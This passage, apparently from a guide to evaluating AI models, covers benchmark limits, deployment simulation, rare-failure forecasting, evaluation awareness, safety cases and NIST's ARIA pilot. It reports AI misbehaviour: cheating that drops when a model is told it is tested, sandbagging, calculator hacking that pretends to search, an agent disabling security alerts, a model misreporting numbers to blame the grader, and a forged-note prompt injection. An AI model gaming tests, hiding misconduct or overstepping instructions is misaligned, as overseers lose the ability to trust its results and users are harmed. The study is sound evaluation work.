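The rule of three applies only to messages like the ones in the test. If real messages differ, as the injury reports did, the assistant could fail at any rate in use, no matter how many test messages it passed.

Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations. The benchmark prompts had a text similarity of about 0.18 with each other and about 0.06 with the user queries. This supports Kaur's conclusion that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, though real queries cover so many subjects that they might also have a low similarity with each other.

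Kaur limits the conclusion to ordinary use. Benchmarks of harmful requests are meant to resemble attacks, and they might do that well even if they look nothing like everyday conversation. Checking whether they do would require a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one.

OpenAI has tried to make its tests more representative by using real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take conversations with an earlier model, remove its last reply and have the new model write another. They count the faults in the new replies to forecast how common those faults will be after release, then check the forecasts against what happens. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that a typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

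In a comparison limited to prohibited content, the simulation correctly predicted whether faults would become more or less common 92% of the time when their frequency changed by at least half, compared with 54% for prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that every fault would stay as common as in the previous model.

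The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser to do arithmetic while pretending to search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, but the actual figure was 35.2. Sampling error alone would not normally explain this gap, since even two cases in a simulation of 100,000 conversations would give an upper limit of about 6. The main cause was that the simulation ran the model differently from the live service, so using real conversations was not enough to make the test realistic.

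GPT-5.1, an earlier model in which calculator hacking had first appeared, served as a positive control. Williams and colleagues found that an automated audit of its simulated conversations would have caught the fault before release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fault, and a fairly common one.

Researchers outside OpenAI can use public conversations instead. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used about 100,000 conversations from 2023 and 2024, enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of a fault with a rate of 0.003%. Their estimates were usually within about a factor of ten of the real rates. The old conversations rarely involve tools or longer tasks, and the errors for faults connected with these were about 37 times larger than for other faults.

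### Forecasting failures from small tests

OpenAI says its method can't measure faults that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, but a popular model may receive billions of messages a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposes a way to predict rare failures from a much smaller test. It estimates each prompt's probability of producing the harmful output, even when the model's reply was safe. A test is more worrying if its worst prompt has a one-in-50 chance of producing that output than if the chance is one in a billion, although both tests may come back clean. Kaur's limits don't rule out such forecasts, because they assume that the evaluator records only whether each trial passed or failed.

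Jones and colleagues take the ten prompts with the highest probabilities of a harmful answer and extend the trend to larger numbers of prompts. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 typically has a probability of 10<sup>−8</sup>, and the worst in 1,000 has 10<sup>−6</sup>. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. They assume it will shrink by another quarter with each further tenfold increase, to 4.5 for 10,000 prompts and about 3.4 for 100,000. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts is then a probability of about one in 2,400, even if the model gave no harmful answers in the test.

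They tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the probability for the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, that share was 72%, and 34% of the forecasts were too low. An error that large could easily change a release decision, but a clean result on 900 prompts would give no estimate for the worst prompt.

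Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but misses the same instructions worded differently. The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as in the test, and that attackers won't adapt to the model's replies. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for up to hundreds of thousands of prompts, so using the method for billions means trusting the trend well beyond the range they tested.

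When an attacker keeps repeating the same requests, a forecast based on the average success rate across requests overstates how many will eventually succeed. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) instead use a beta-binomial model to estimate how the success rate varies between requests. Their forecasts were closer to the results of 10,000 attempts per request than those of earlier methods. Their method also treats attempts as independent, so it doesn't cover an attacker who learns from failure.

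Jones and colleagues rely on one sentence, a limitation that Angell and colleagues address by estimating the probability of any harmful answer. They alter the model's internal workings to make harmful answers more common, sample from this unsafe version and correct for the alteration. If the unsafe version gives a harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, that answer counts as one thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial models.

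Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes of wording can make a forecast useless. When they asked Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, its estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million, but it rose to 19% with the riskiest of 25 paraphrases. They could still forecast the worst case among new prompts, but only by testing a random sample of paraphrases from the same collection.

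More recent methods can estimate the probability of rarer events or need less access to the model. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion, but on two small models and for artificial events that could be checked independently. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) requires only sending prompts and reading the replies.

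Eshra and colleagues estimate the probability of a rare failure in steps. For example, they might find the tenth of prompts that produce the longest replies, search among similar prompts for the tenth that produce the longest replies, and repeat. Three steps reach an event with a probability of one in 1,000. They used as few as 200 queries to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce excessively long replies. They generated the prompts at random from another model's vocabulary, and warn that the probabilities should be used to compare models under the same conditions, not to estimate how often users will see the fault.

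## Failures that all three methods can miss

Suppose the retailer finishes its repairs and tests the assistant again. The benchmark score is good, the red teamer finds nothing in five days, and the staff read several hundred transcripts without seeing a serious fault. The managers reason that a serious fault would have had to get past three separate checks, so if each method misses 30% of such faults, only 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) would escape all three.

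That is correct only if the methods miss faults independently, so that a fault the benchmark misses is no harder than any other for the red teamer to find. Suppose instead that 20% of serious faults are invisible to every method, and that each method misses 12.5% of the rest. Each still misses 30% on its own, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. But the share that all three miss is now

$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.125^3 \approx 0.202$$

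or about 20%, more than seven times the managers' figure. If an assistant without serious faults always passes, three clean results divide the odds of a serious fault by about 5, not 37.

A good fourth method with the same blind spot would leave the total at about 20%. A much cruder method that misses 60% of faults, both overall and among those the other methods miss, would cut it to about 12%. The retailer would therefore gain more from the cruder method, because it catches some of the faults that the others can't.

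Comparing what the methods found won't reveal the blind spot. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next, and the retailer could estimate the number of faults the same way. Suppose there are 100 faults, and the benchmark and the red teamer each find 70. If the methods are independent, about 49 faults will be on both lists, and the estimate will be 70 × 70 / 49 = 100. If neither method can detect 20 of the faults, but they are independent on the other 80, about 61 will be on both lists and the estimate will fall to about 80, leaving out the 20 that neither can detect.

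### Faults outside every test

All three methods can miss faults that nobody thought to look for. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a task. Its user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications, so it disabled security alerts.

Similarly, when a customer asks the retailer's assistant to stop sending her emails, it might remove her from the list for safety recalls as well as the marketing list. The benchmark would count this as correct because she has been unsubscribed, as the answer key requires. The red teamer would miss the mistake because he is looking for attackers, and this is an ordinary customer. The care worker would see only a polite exchange that ends with a thank-you, because the transcript doesn't show the recall list.

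All three methods can also miss a failure if their tests differ from real use in the same way. If every conversation the retailer tests ends within an hour, none of its methods can find a fault that appears when a customer returns to the same chat for a week. In July 2026, OpenAI described pausing internal use of a model built for long tasks after incidents of this general kind. It concluded that tests should match the mix and length of real tasks, and turned the failures into new adversarial tests. Improving the model's results on those tests also made it behave more safely in use.

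Sometimes the system changes after the tests. A week after the final round, a contractor connects the assistant to the courier's software so that it can redirect parcels. The model is the same, so nobody thinks to repeat the tests, but all three clean results now describe a system the retailer no longer uses. Williams and colleagues found that for a typical kind of fault, the rate varied more during the life of one OpenAI release than between one release and the next. They caution that changes to the models' instructions and other adjustments complicate this comparison, but those changes can also make a developer's test results out of date.

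### Training on the signal used for testing

A clean result is also weaker evidence of good behaviour if the developer used the same test to decide when to stop training. In a comment on a system card, nostalgebraist notes that the developer ran the same evaluations on many snapshots of a model and used the results to guide its training. He infers an unstated rule: keep training until the model passes enough of the tests. A model would pass whether it had become well behaved or had learned to recognise the tests.

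Luck can produce the same effect without any learning. Suppose the retailer tries 20 versions of the assistant's instructions on its 520 hostile messages and launches one that has no failures. A version that fails on 0.5% of such messages has only a 7% chance of passing all 520. If all 20 versions are that bad and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 78%. The retailer can guard against this by testing the chosen version on a second set of messages that nobody used in making the choice.

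Testing a model with a new group of users won't help if user approval is a misleading measure of quality. OpenAI used user approval both to train GPT-4o and to test it, so new users could share the preference that had shaped the model.

### When the model guesses what the test is for

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. It can affect all three methods because a benchmark, an attack and a staged conversation may all look artificial. The usual worry is that a model will behave better during the test than afterwards.

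Two OpenAI researchers found the opposite in a study published on 3 November 2026, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026). They compared how six models behaved in a safety evaluation and in comparable real situations. According to the news site Infobae, the test measured whether agents heed warnings, and the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points.

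The models' written reasoning suggests an explanation. It mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of cases in real use. Success depended on what the models inferred the test was for. The success rate was 46.1% overall, but it was 61.3% when a model correctly inferred that it should respect warnings and 22.8% when it inferred that the test was about resisting instructions planted by an attacker.

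A wrong guess about what is being tested could lead to the wrong action. Suppose an order record contains the note "Do not refund: fraud team is investigating." An assistant that expects a test of prompt injection may treat the note as the attack and pay the refund, while one that expects a test of obedience to warnings will stop. The retailer could create this problem itself if it responded to the delivery-note fraud by telling the assistant to ignore instructions in order records.

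The link between guesses and success could have another cause, such as harder tasks producing more wrong guesses. Hsu and Arnesen therefore changed what they told the models. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct or incorrect objective changed the success rate substantially, in opposite directions. This is good evidence that a model's idea of the objective can change its behaviour, though it doesn't prove that wrong guesses caused the whole gap between the test and real use. Infobae reports that the researchers also acknowledge that they could only roughly match test and real cases, and that six models are a small sample.

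The test was still useful for comparing models, since OpenAI reports that those with better scores also tended to do better in real use. A developer could reasonably use it to choose between two versions, but not to predict how often either would ignore a warning.

### Why the bias can go either way

Other experiments show the more familiar effect, that a model can behave better when an evaluation is mentioned. *HarvestBench* (2026) describes a game in which models can avoid running over animals by accepting some loss. One Claude model, Sonnet, killed 19% of the animals under the ordinary instructions and 10% when the researchers mentioned an evaluation. A smaller model, Haiku, showed no significant change. When the researchers said that the treatment of animals would count towards the score, both models killed fewer than 1%.

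*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a forum post by peralice (2026), describes a similar test of cheating. Adding one line to the task, which said that it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, reduced cheating by Anthropic's Fable 5.2 from 34% of attempts to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, but the difference between the versions is a good reason not to apply one model's correction to the next.

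Anthropic researchers have also produced a model that behaves worse when it expects to be graded. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how they trained a version of Claude on badly made tasks that rewarded cheating. On safety tests that had nothing to do with grading, the model did no worse than the ordinary one and refused to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to misbehave on such tests by saying they would grade it and making the grader visible.

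Suspecting a test can lead a model to act more safely or less safely, and a single benchmark can contain examples of both. *SayDo* (2026) tests whether models controlling simulated robots take hazardous actions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the cases where its reasoning mentioned a test, and in 39% of the others. In one run, a model suspected that the right answer was to refuse, but decided that the test "probably wants the pour done", and poured.

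A model might also recognise a test of dangerous ability and do badly on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic considers this possibility in its 2026 Risk Report. People could instruct the model to underperform, or it could do so on its own, perhaps to improve its chances of release. The test would then wrongly indicate that the model lacks the ability, and a red teamer or expert who relied on the model's help to explore the same ability might be misled too.

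Evaluators therefore need to estimate how awareness of being tested affects each model on each kind of test, rather than marking every safety score down. One way is to run the same tasks with no mention of testing, with a general mention, with the correct objective stated, and with an incorrect one stated. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) recommends treating such disclosure as an experimental variable. Every model in the study became less favourable to war when told that the test was about alignment with human values. The paper points out that this doesn't establish deception, since people also answer differently after learning what a questionnaire is about.

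How often a model recognises a test doesn't show how much that recognition changes its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models' statements that they were in a test had little effect on what they did. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post about Claude Mythos 5.2, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic's audit found signs of awareness shaping a choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic derived the figure from the model's internal activity, so it can include awareness that the model never put into words. According to cheema, the system card gives little idea of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers know that the audit may be biased but can't adjust for it.

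### Testing on real conversations

Developers can also try to give the model fewer signs that it is being tested. The deployment simulation described earlier does this by having the new model continue real conversations. For the main study, Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

To check whether the simulation looked like a test, researchers gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's behaviour to separate copies of the model and asked whether each came from an evaluation. The copies classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each traditional test as evaluations, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. They classified only 5.12% of simulated conversations as evaluations, almost the same as the 5.38% for real ones.

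These figures show whether GPT-5.2 can recognise a test when asked, not how often it does so unprompted. Williams and colleagues also searched the reasoning behind the original replies for statements that the model was in an alignment evaluation. They found such statements in 26.8% of transcripts from tests of scheming (secretly working against its developer's or user's wishes), 0.007% of simulated conversations and 0.018% of real ones. When asked, the copies had recognised nearly every transcript from the scheming tests as a test, so the absence of such statements is poor evidence that a model doesn't suspect it is being tested.

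A simulation can look real and still give wrong forecasts. For example, calculator hacking was about 21 times as common with GPT-5.4 as the simulation had predicted. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own conversations. Because the model and the conversations were the same, differences from its live behaviour had to come mainly from how they ran the model. They estimate that the largest error for any fault would have been only about 2.5-fold if the simulation had matched the live service perfectly. They suspect the main cause was a difference in the software used to produce replies, which they have since corrected.

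The simulation also leaves out some kinds of use. The main study excluded business accounts, other companies' software connected directly to the models, and conversations with attached files. A fault that appears only when the model reads a customer's spreadsheet would therefore not show up.

Tools are harder to simulate. If an unreleased model can delete real files during a test, the test may cause the harm it is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 Codex sessions from OpenAI's own staff. At first, an automated judge shown a real and a simulated continuation side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. They then gave the second model the original session, a copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%,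 close to the 50% expected from guessing.

That judge was based on GPT-5.4, and later models may detect things it missed. OpenAI now warns that inconsistent tool responses can reveal a simulation even when the task came from real use, and that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may seem artificial to the next. This is more pressing with its newer models, since GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to an OpenAI finding quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

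### Making an artificial test more believable

Real conversations rarely contain temptations such as an unexpected chance to copy confidential files, so evaluators have to invent them. Petri is an Anthropic tool in which one AI model, the auditor, plays the user and the tools in an invented scenario while another model responds. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two attempts to make the scenarios more believable. A classifier checks each of the auditor's moves and sends back any that look implausible for a rewrite, and staff rewrote the scenarios with more background and specific names.

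Some clues that a model is being tested are easy to remove, such as inconsistent tool responses and bait left in plain view, but others are part of the test. If evaluators want to know what a model does with unusual authority over a company's accounts, they have to give it that authority, even though doing so may itself be a clue.

Together, the two changes reduced how often Claude models mentioned being tested by a median of 47.3%. This is a relative drop, so a model that had mentioned it in 40% of conversations would still do so in about 21%. Anthropic expects that unspoken awareness also fell, but has no firm evidence of how much.

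As a side effect of the changes, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Staff read the transcripts and found a more likely explanation than better behaviour: some models had missed the opportunities to misbehave, which now came later in the conversation, among ordinary material. A clean result from those conversations is weak evidence that a model would behave well if it noticed such an opportunity. Evaluators should count how often a model notices the opportunity and report its behaviour in those cases separately.

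According to Business Standard, Anthropic has since based some scenarios on real internal transcripts and supported them with realistic infrastructure. The company acknowledges in its risk report that measures of test awareness are imperfect and that models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect. It intends to keep other lines of argument for safety alongside these tests, which is sensible because nobody can yet measure how much awareness remains.

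### Whether human readers escape the problem

A care worker who reads the transcripts a week later doesn't provide an independent check, even though she can't influence what the assistant did. If the assistant guarded addresses because it recognised the red teamer, the transcripts will show a careful assistant. Her judgement of them may be entirely correct and still not apply to how the assistant treats customers.

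People are good at noticing that a test is artificial. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 experiment in which two human reviewers tried to tell tests from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.81 for chat transcripts and 0.996 for transcripts of agents using tools. The retailer could ask its staff to flag conversations that look staged, and give those less weight, but the staff would still have to guess how the assistant would have behaved in a real conversation.

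A model's account of its own work can also mislead readers. When peralice skimmed Fable 5.2's attempts that an automated grader had marked as cheating, the model's explanations made the grader look faulty. A closer look showed that the numbers in those explanations differed from the ones in the model's code. Someone checking the retailer's assistant should therefore compare its messages with the refund records and the recall list.

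Trying the assistant in person doesn't fully avoid the problem either. Williams and colleagues report that many of the real conversations wrongly classified as evaluations came from users informally testing the model. If the returns manager spends an afternoon asking the assistant trick questions, that may also look like an evaluation.

Conversations with real customers provide the best protection, because they are what the tests are meant to predict. OpenAI cautions, however, that monitors miss some failures, that rare failures may take a long time to appear, and that when a safeguard blocks an action, it also hides what the model would have done next. To avoid exposing customers to the assistant's mistakes, the retailer could have it draft replies to incoming messages for two weeks while staff send their own. This would be close to real use for questions about deadlines, but for refunds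 the retailer would have to fake the confirmation that the money had gone out, and the assistant could infer from a badly made fake that it was being tested.

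## Combining the results into one assessment

The retailer's managers now have a benchmark score, a red teamer's report, several hundred transcripts and two weeks of draft replies. To combine these into one assessment, they should write down each claim they want to make and decide which evidence would support it.

| Claim | Method that should lead | Method that should check it |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a harmful ability | Capability benchmark, with the best tools and prompting the evaluators can manage | Human judgement: experts try to get real help from the model, or beginners take part in an uplift trial |
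| Its safeguards hold | Adversarial testing, with a stated threat model and budget | Benchmark of old attacks and harmless requests, to catch regressions and needless refusals |
| It behaves well in ordinary use | Human judgement: people read a random sample of real or realistic conversations | Adversarial testing, to look for faults too rare to turn up in the sample |
| It is useful | Human judgement: a field test or randomised trial of whether people get their task done | Capability benchmark with checked answers, since people may be happy with wrong ones |

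Evaluators should rely first on benchmarks when assessing harmful abilities, because clear and complete questions make the task easier for the model. A model that fails them even with good tools and many attempts is unlikely to be much help to a beginner whose questions are vague or incomplete. A high score is weaker evidence of danger, as the virus laboratory trial showed. Experts can check whether a low score came from a poor harness or from questions that didn't measure the ability.

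Question-and-answer tests are less suited to judging behaviour, and ordinary conversations are a better place to start. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) notes that a model can answer that lying is wrong and still lie when telling the truth has bad consequences. It also cites research suggesting that developers' own red teams favour the harms they have thought of over those that users might raise.

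The claims also depend on one another. If a model can't help anyone build a weapon, it matters little whether an attacker can get past its refusals on the subject. If the model can help, the case for releasing it depends on the safeguards, and the red teamers need a bigger budget. Developers should therefore test for harmful abilities early enough to change the rest of the testing plan.

### Turning one method's findings into another's tests

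When OpenAI's AI auditors find a fault that its fixed tests don't cover, OpenAI confirms it and builds a new fixed test, which it uses to compare models and try out fixes. The retailer can do the same with the delivery-note attack. An engineer saves ten wordings of the note, counts the attack as successful if the assistant issues a refund to a new card, and runs each wording 20 times against every new version of the assistant. If the attack fails in all 200 runs, that is good evidence that those notes no longer work. It is weaker evidence about other forged notes if the engineers saw all ten wordings while writing the fix, so the red teamer should withhold a few.

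Turning a complaint into a benchmark task takes more work, because somebody has to decide what the assistant should have done. Suppose the staff write 200 tasks from complaints and the assistant gets 120 right. Adding these 200 tasks to the original 1,000 messages lowers its score from 94.8% to 89.0%, although the assistant hasn't changed. The combined score also doesn't estimate how well the assistant serves a typical customer, so the staff should report the two sets separately.

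Users don't complain about faults they haven't noticed. OpenAI reports that reasoning models can find some of these faults from subtle signs in a conversation.

Benchmark results can also help people decide which conversations to read. The assistant got 18 messages about sale items wrong, and a member of staff can read those conversations in under an hour instead of reading all 1,000. Surprisingly good results are worth checking too, since a model may have copied or remembered the answers.

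Some findings require more than a new test. After the incidents with its model for long tasks, OpenAI also began monitoring whole sequences of actions and gave users more control over the model before restoring limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. A team that only tests for known faults will end up using all three methods to look for the same things, so red teamers and transcript readers also need time to look for faults that nobody has reported.

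### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST has tried to combine all three kinds of evidence in a single score. In its pilot, five organisations submitted seven applications for up to three tasks (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, NIST, November 2025).

In the *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024), each task was a harmless stand-in for a more serious risk. In TV Spoilers, an application had to discuss a series without giving away later episodes, much as a model might have to withhold information about dangerous biological materials. In Meal Planner, it had to respect users' diets and allergies, which stood in for the risk of serving some groups worse than others. In Pathfinder, it had to plan trips without confidently inventing facts.

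The stand-ins let NIST run the tests without handling dangerous or personal information, but they are weak evidence about the risks they represent, because a model may have been trained extensively to refuse questions about pathogens but not to withhold the ending of *Friends*.

Every application went through model testing, red teaming and field testing. For model testing, an engineer typically ran a short script. The meal planner's script had eight prompts about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, including versions for a vegetarian and a person with a nut allergy. Red teamers tried to make the application reveal what it should withhold, or withhold what it should share. For Pathfinder, their instructions suggested trying to get driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. Field testers looked for information they might want in daily life and stopped when they felt they had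 it. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports 51 red teamers and 19 field testers.

Annotators then marked the dialogues, while the red teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires. Field testers rated how helpful, accurate and complete the information was. Red teamers reported how many attacks they had tried and how many had worked. Another question let them describe harmful output unrelated to the task. This gave them a way to report effects "not known ahead of time", which Mark Przybocki of NIST argues human testers can reveal, in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*.

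NIST converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 10, with higher scores for greater risk, and published the results for three applications as examples:

| | Application A: Pathfinder | Application B: TV Spoilers | Application C: Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

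Each application's overall score is the worst of its three scores, and that score came from a different kind of test for each application. Leaving out any one method would have made one of the applications look safer.

NIST warns that comparisons between the columns are not meaningful, because each is a different application doing a different task, so the results don't show that the travel planner is the safest of the three. Greenberg and colleagues also decline to rank the underlying models, because the scores don't yet account for measurement uncertainty.

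### What lay behind the ARIA scores

The TV assistant's field testers gave it the best possible score for avoiding spoilers (0.0) and a good one for accuracy (1.67), but 5.00, the middle of the scale, for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction. These scores would fit an assistant that avoids spoilers by saying too little. NIST's analysts summarised the five ratings by their median, 5.00. Using the mean, 3.33, would have lowered the field-testing score to about 3.46 and made red teaming the worst result.

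The meal planner scored much worse with scripted prompts than with real users. Greenberg and colleagues suggest three possible explanations: the users may have missed faults that annotators caught, the application may handle single automated prompts poorly, or the prompts may not resemble real meal planning. They also caution that the high scores came from small samples.

The annotators' scores count against the first explanation, that users overlooked faults. The annotators answered the same five questions about both sets of dialogues, and their scores averaged 6.30 for the scripted dialogues and 2.84 for the field-test ones. Neither figure includes users' opinions, so users overlooking faults can't explain the gap. The script seems a more likely cause. One of its prompts is a question about whether the ingredients should include cheese, which makes little sense unless it follows a recipe.

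The annotators' judgements were also unsettled. Seven people annotated 508 dialogues, and four of them assessed whether an application had violated a guardrail. NIST reports 185 answers of "yes", 445 of "no" and 111 of "unable to determine", so the annotators could not decide in 15% of the cases where they reached that question. NIST also gives figures after calibration, a stage in which annotators receive feedback, according to its *ARIA Annotation*. The share of "yes" among definite answers fell from 29% before calibration to 18% after it.

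These totals don't show how often two annotators disagreed about the same dialogue, so they aren't enough to calculate a kappa. The calibrated figures also cover only 267 answers, which may be about an easier mix of dialogues. Even so, a company might reasonably launch an application at one of those rates but not the other.

In field testing, the annotators' score for superfluous information was 7.41 or 7.42 for all three applications, even though the applications did quite different things. The whole pilot had only 65 annotations in that category, and the similarity probably has more to do with how NIST processed the scores than with how the applications behaved.

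### Averages and worst scores

Greenberg and colleagues call the structure behind these scores a measurement tree. Individual answers are at the bottom, each score above them summarises the ones below it, and the designers choose how to calculate that summary at each step. In the pilot, NIST mostly used averages at the lower levels and took the maximum at the top.

Suppose a company would accept a meal planner with an overall score of up to 5. (The limit is invented, and NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* cautions that the programme is not for oversight or certification.) By the published rule, application C fails with 6.30. If the company took the average instead, it would get

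$$\frac{6.30+3.39+2.80}{3} = 4.16$$

and the same application would pass.

An average uses all the evidence and is less sensitive to a fluke in any one score. But it lets good results make up for a bad one, even when they measure something else. For example, a pleasant conversation about hot dogs doesn't help a customer who has just eaten a nut. Developers can also lower the average by adding easy tests. If the company ran a fourth kind of test and application C scored 1, its average would fall to 3.37, although its faults would not have changed.

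Weighting some results more heavily than others helps only if somebody can defend the weights. Application C would fail on a weighted average if model testing counted for about 60% of the total and the other two shared the rest equally. Nobody can tell from the scores alone whether model testing should count for that much.

Taking the worst score prevents a good result from hiding a bad one, but makes the verdict depend heavily on chance. Suppose an application's true risk is 4 on every test, and each measured score has a standard error of 1. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the average of three scores will exceed 5 about 4% of the time, while the worst of the three will exceed 5 about 40% of the time. With ten tests, the worst score will exceed 5 about 82% of the time. A developer who expects to be judged by this rule therefore has a reason to run fewer tests.

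The rule also treats 5 points of dissatisfaction as equal to 5 points of broken guardrails. Because NIST applied the rule only at the top of the tree, averaging lower down could still hide bad results. Application B would stay within the company's limit with 4.29, although it scored 5.40 for guardrail violations in red teaming and 5.00 in model testing, because NIST averaged those scores with better ones before taking the maximum.

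NIST planned to explore weighting and ways to carry uncertainty through to the final score. In September 2026, it followed the pilot with a planning manual for such evaluations.

### Separate pass marks

The company could instead set a limit for each kind of result and require the application to meet them all. This would be the same as the worst-score rule if every limit were 5, but it has the advantage that the limits can differ. The retailer might tolerate wrong delivery dates in 5% of conversations and wrong return deadlines in 2%, but no successful refund fraud in two five-day campaigns. The staff can also see from a missed limit what needs fixing, which they can't see from an overall score of 6.30.

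Somebody has to justify each pass mark, preferably before seeing the results. A team that has spent months on a product and narrowly misses a 2% limit will be tempted to raise the limit to 2.5%. Adding pass marks also makes it more likely that a product will fail one by chance. The team should therefore decide in advance when it may repeat a test, because a pass mark is worthless if the team can repeat a failed test until the product passes.

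Using separate pass marks also overlooks how the claims depend on one another. A model with weak safeguards against weapons questions may be harmless if it has no useful information about weapons, but it would fail a fixed pass mark for safeguards. Another model might barely pass on both harmful ability and safeguards yet be more dangerous, because it has useful information that an attacker can sometimes extract. Developers can write conditional rules that require stricter safeguards for more capable models, but they then have to explain the reasoning behind the conditions.

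### A written safety case

A safety case sets out that reasoning. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose the retailer wants to let the public ask about deliveries with the refund tool switched off. Its case might include these steps:

- Nobody can get a refund from the assistant, because it has no access to the refund tool. An engineer has checked the permissions on the live system.
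- Customers are unlikely to obtain one another's addresses. Two red teamers each spent five days trying and failed, though both found the leak in an older version used as a positive control.
- Customers who report an injury will reach a person. The assistant passed all 30 test messages to the care team.
- The tests still apply after launch, because staff must repeat them before anyone changes the assistant's tools or instructions.

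A critic can now challenge each step. Two successes out of two are weak evidence that a red teamer would find a leak, and an assistant that mishandles nearly one injury in ten could still pass all 30 messages by luck. The retailer might respond by having staff check every conversation that mentions an injury, which would strengthen the case without improving the assistant's score on any test. Evidence about permissions, staffing and monitoring is hard to include in an average of test scores.

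For application C, the company could not simply average the 6.30 with the other scores, or base its decision on that score alone. It would have to find out why model testing went badly, perhaps by running the same eight prompts as one continuous conversation and having annotators mark the results without knowing which script produced them. It would also need to count the recipes that contained an allergen. Annotators gave application C scores of 5.33, 4.24 and 2.50 for guardrail violations in model testing, red teaming and field testing, but a violation could also be a dish that somebody disliked or a refusal to give a harmless recipe, so these scores don't show how often the application would give an allergic customer an unsafe recipe.

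The main weakness of a safety case is that the people who write it usually want to launch the product. They can choose favourable evidence and describe it persuasively, and a bad case can look thorough because it is long. Even careful readers may disagree about whether the argument succeeds. The retailer should have someone outside the team write the strongest objections and state beforehand what would make it withdraw the assistant, such as one confirmed leak of an address.

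Writing a case also takes much longer than calculating a score, so it makes sense to reserve written cases for a first launch or a new power, such as paying refunds, and to use fixed tests with separate pass marks for routine changes. Results against those pass marks can also serve as evidence in a written case. The retailer can keep an average to track progress from month to month, but it shouldn't use that average to approve a launch.

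### OpenAI's scheme for measuring alignment

In a post on 3 December 2026, OpenAI described how it measures alignment, meaning how closely a model behaves as intended. It combines fixed tests, observation during training and use, and AI auditors that search for misbehaviour.

OpenAI uses the fixed tests to compare models and catch regressions. They check agents for known faults, such as getting around an explicit restriction, hiding an obstacle from the user or carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026), such tests cover only known risks in selected environments. Evaluation awareness can also distort their results.

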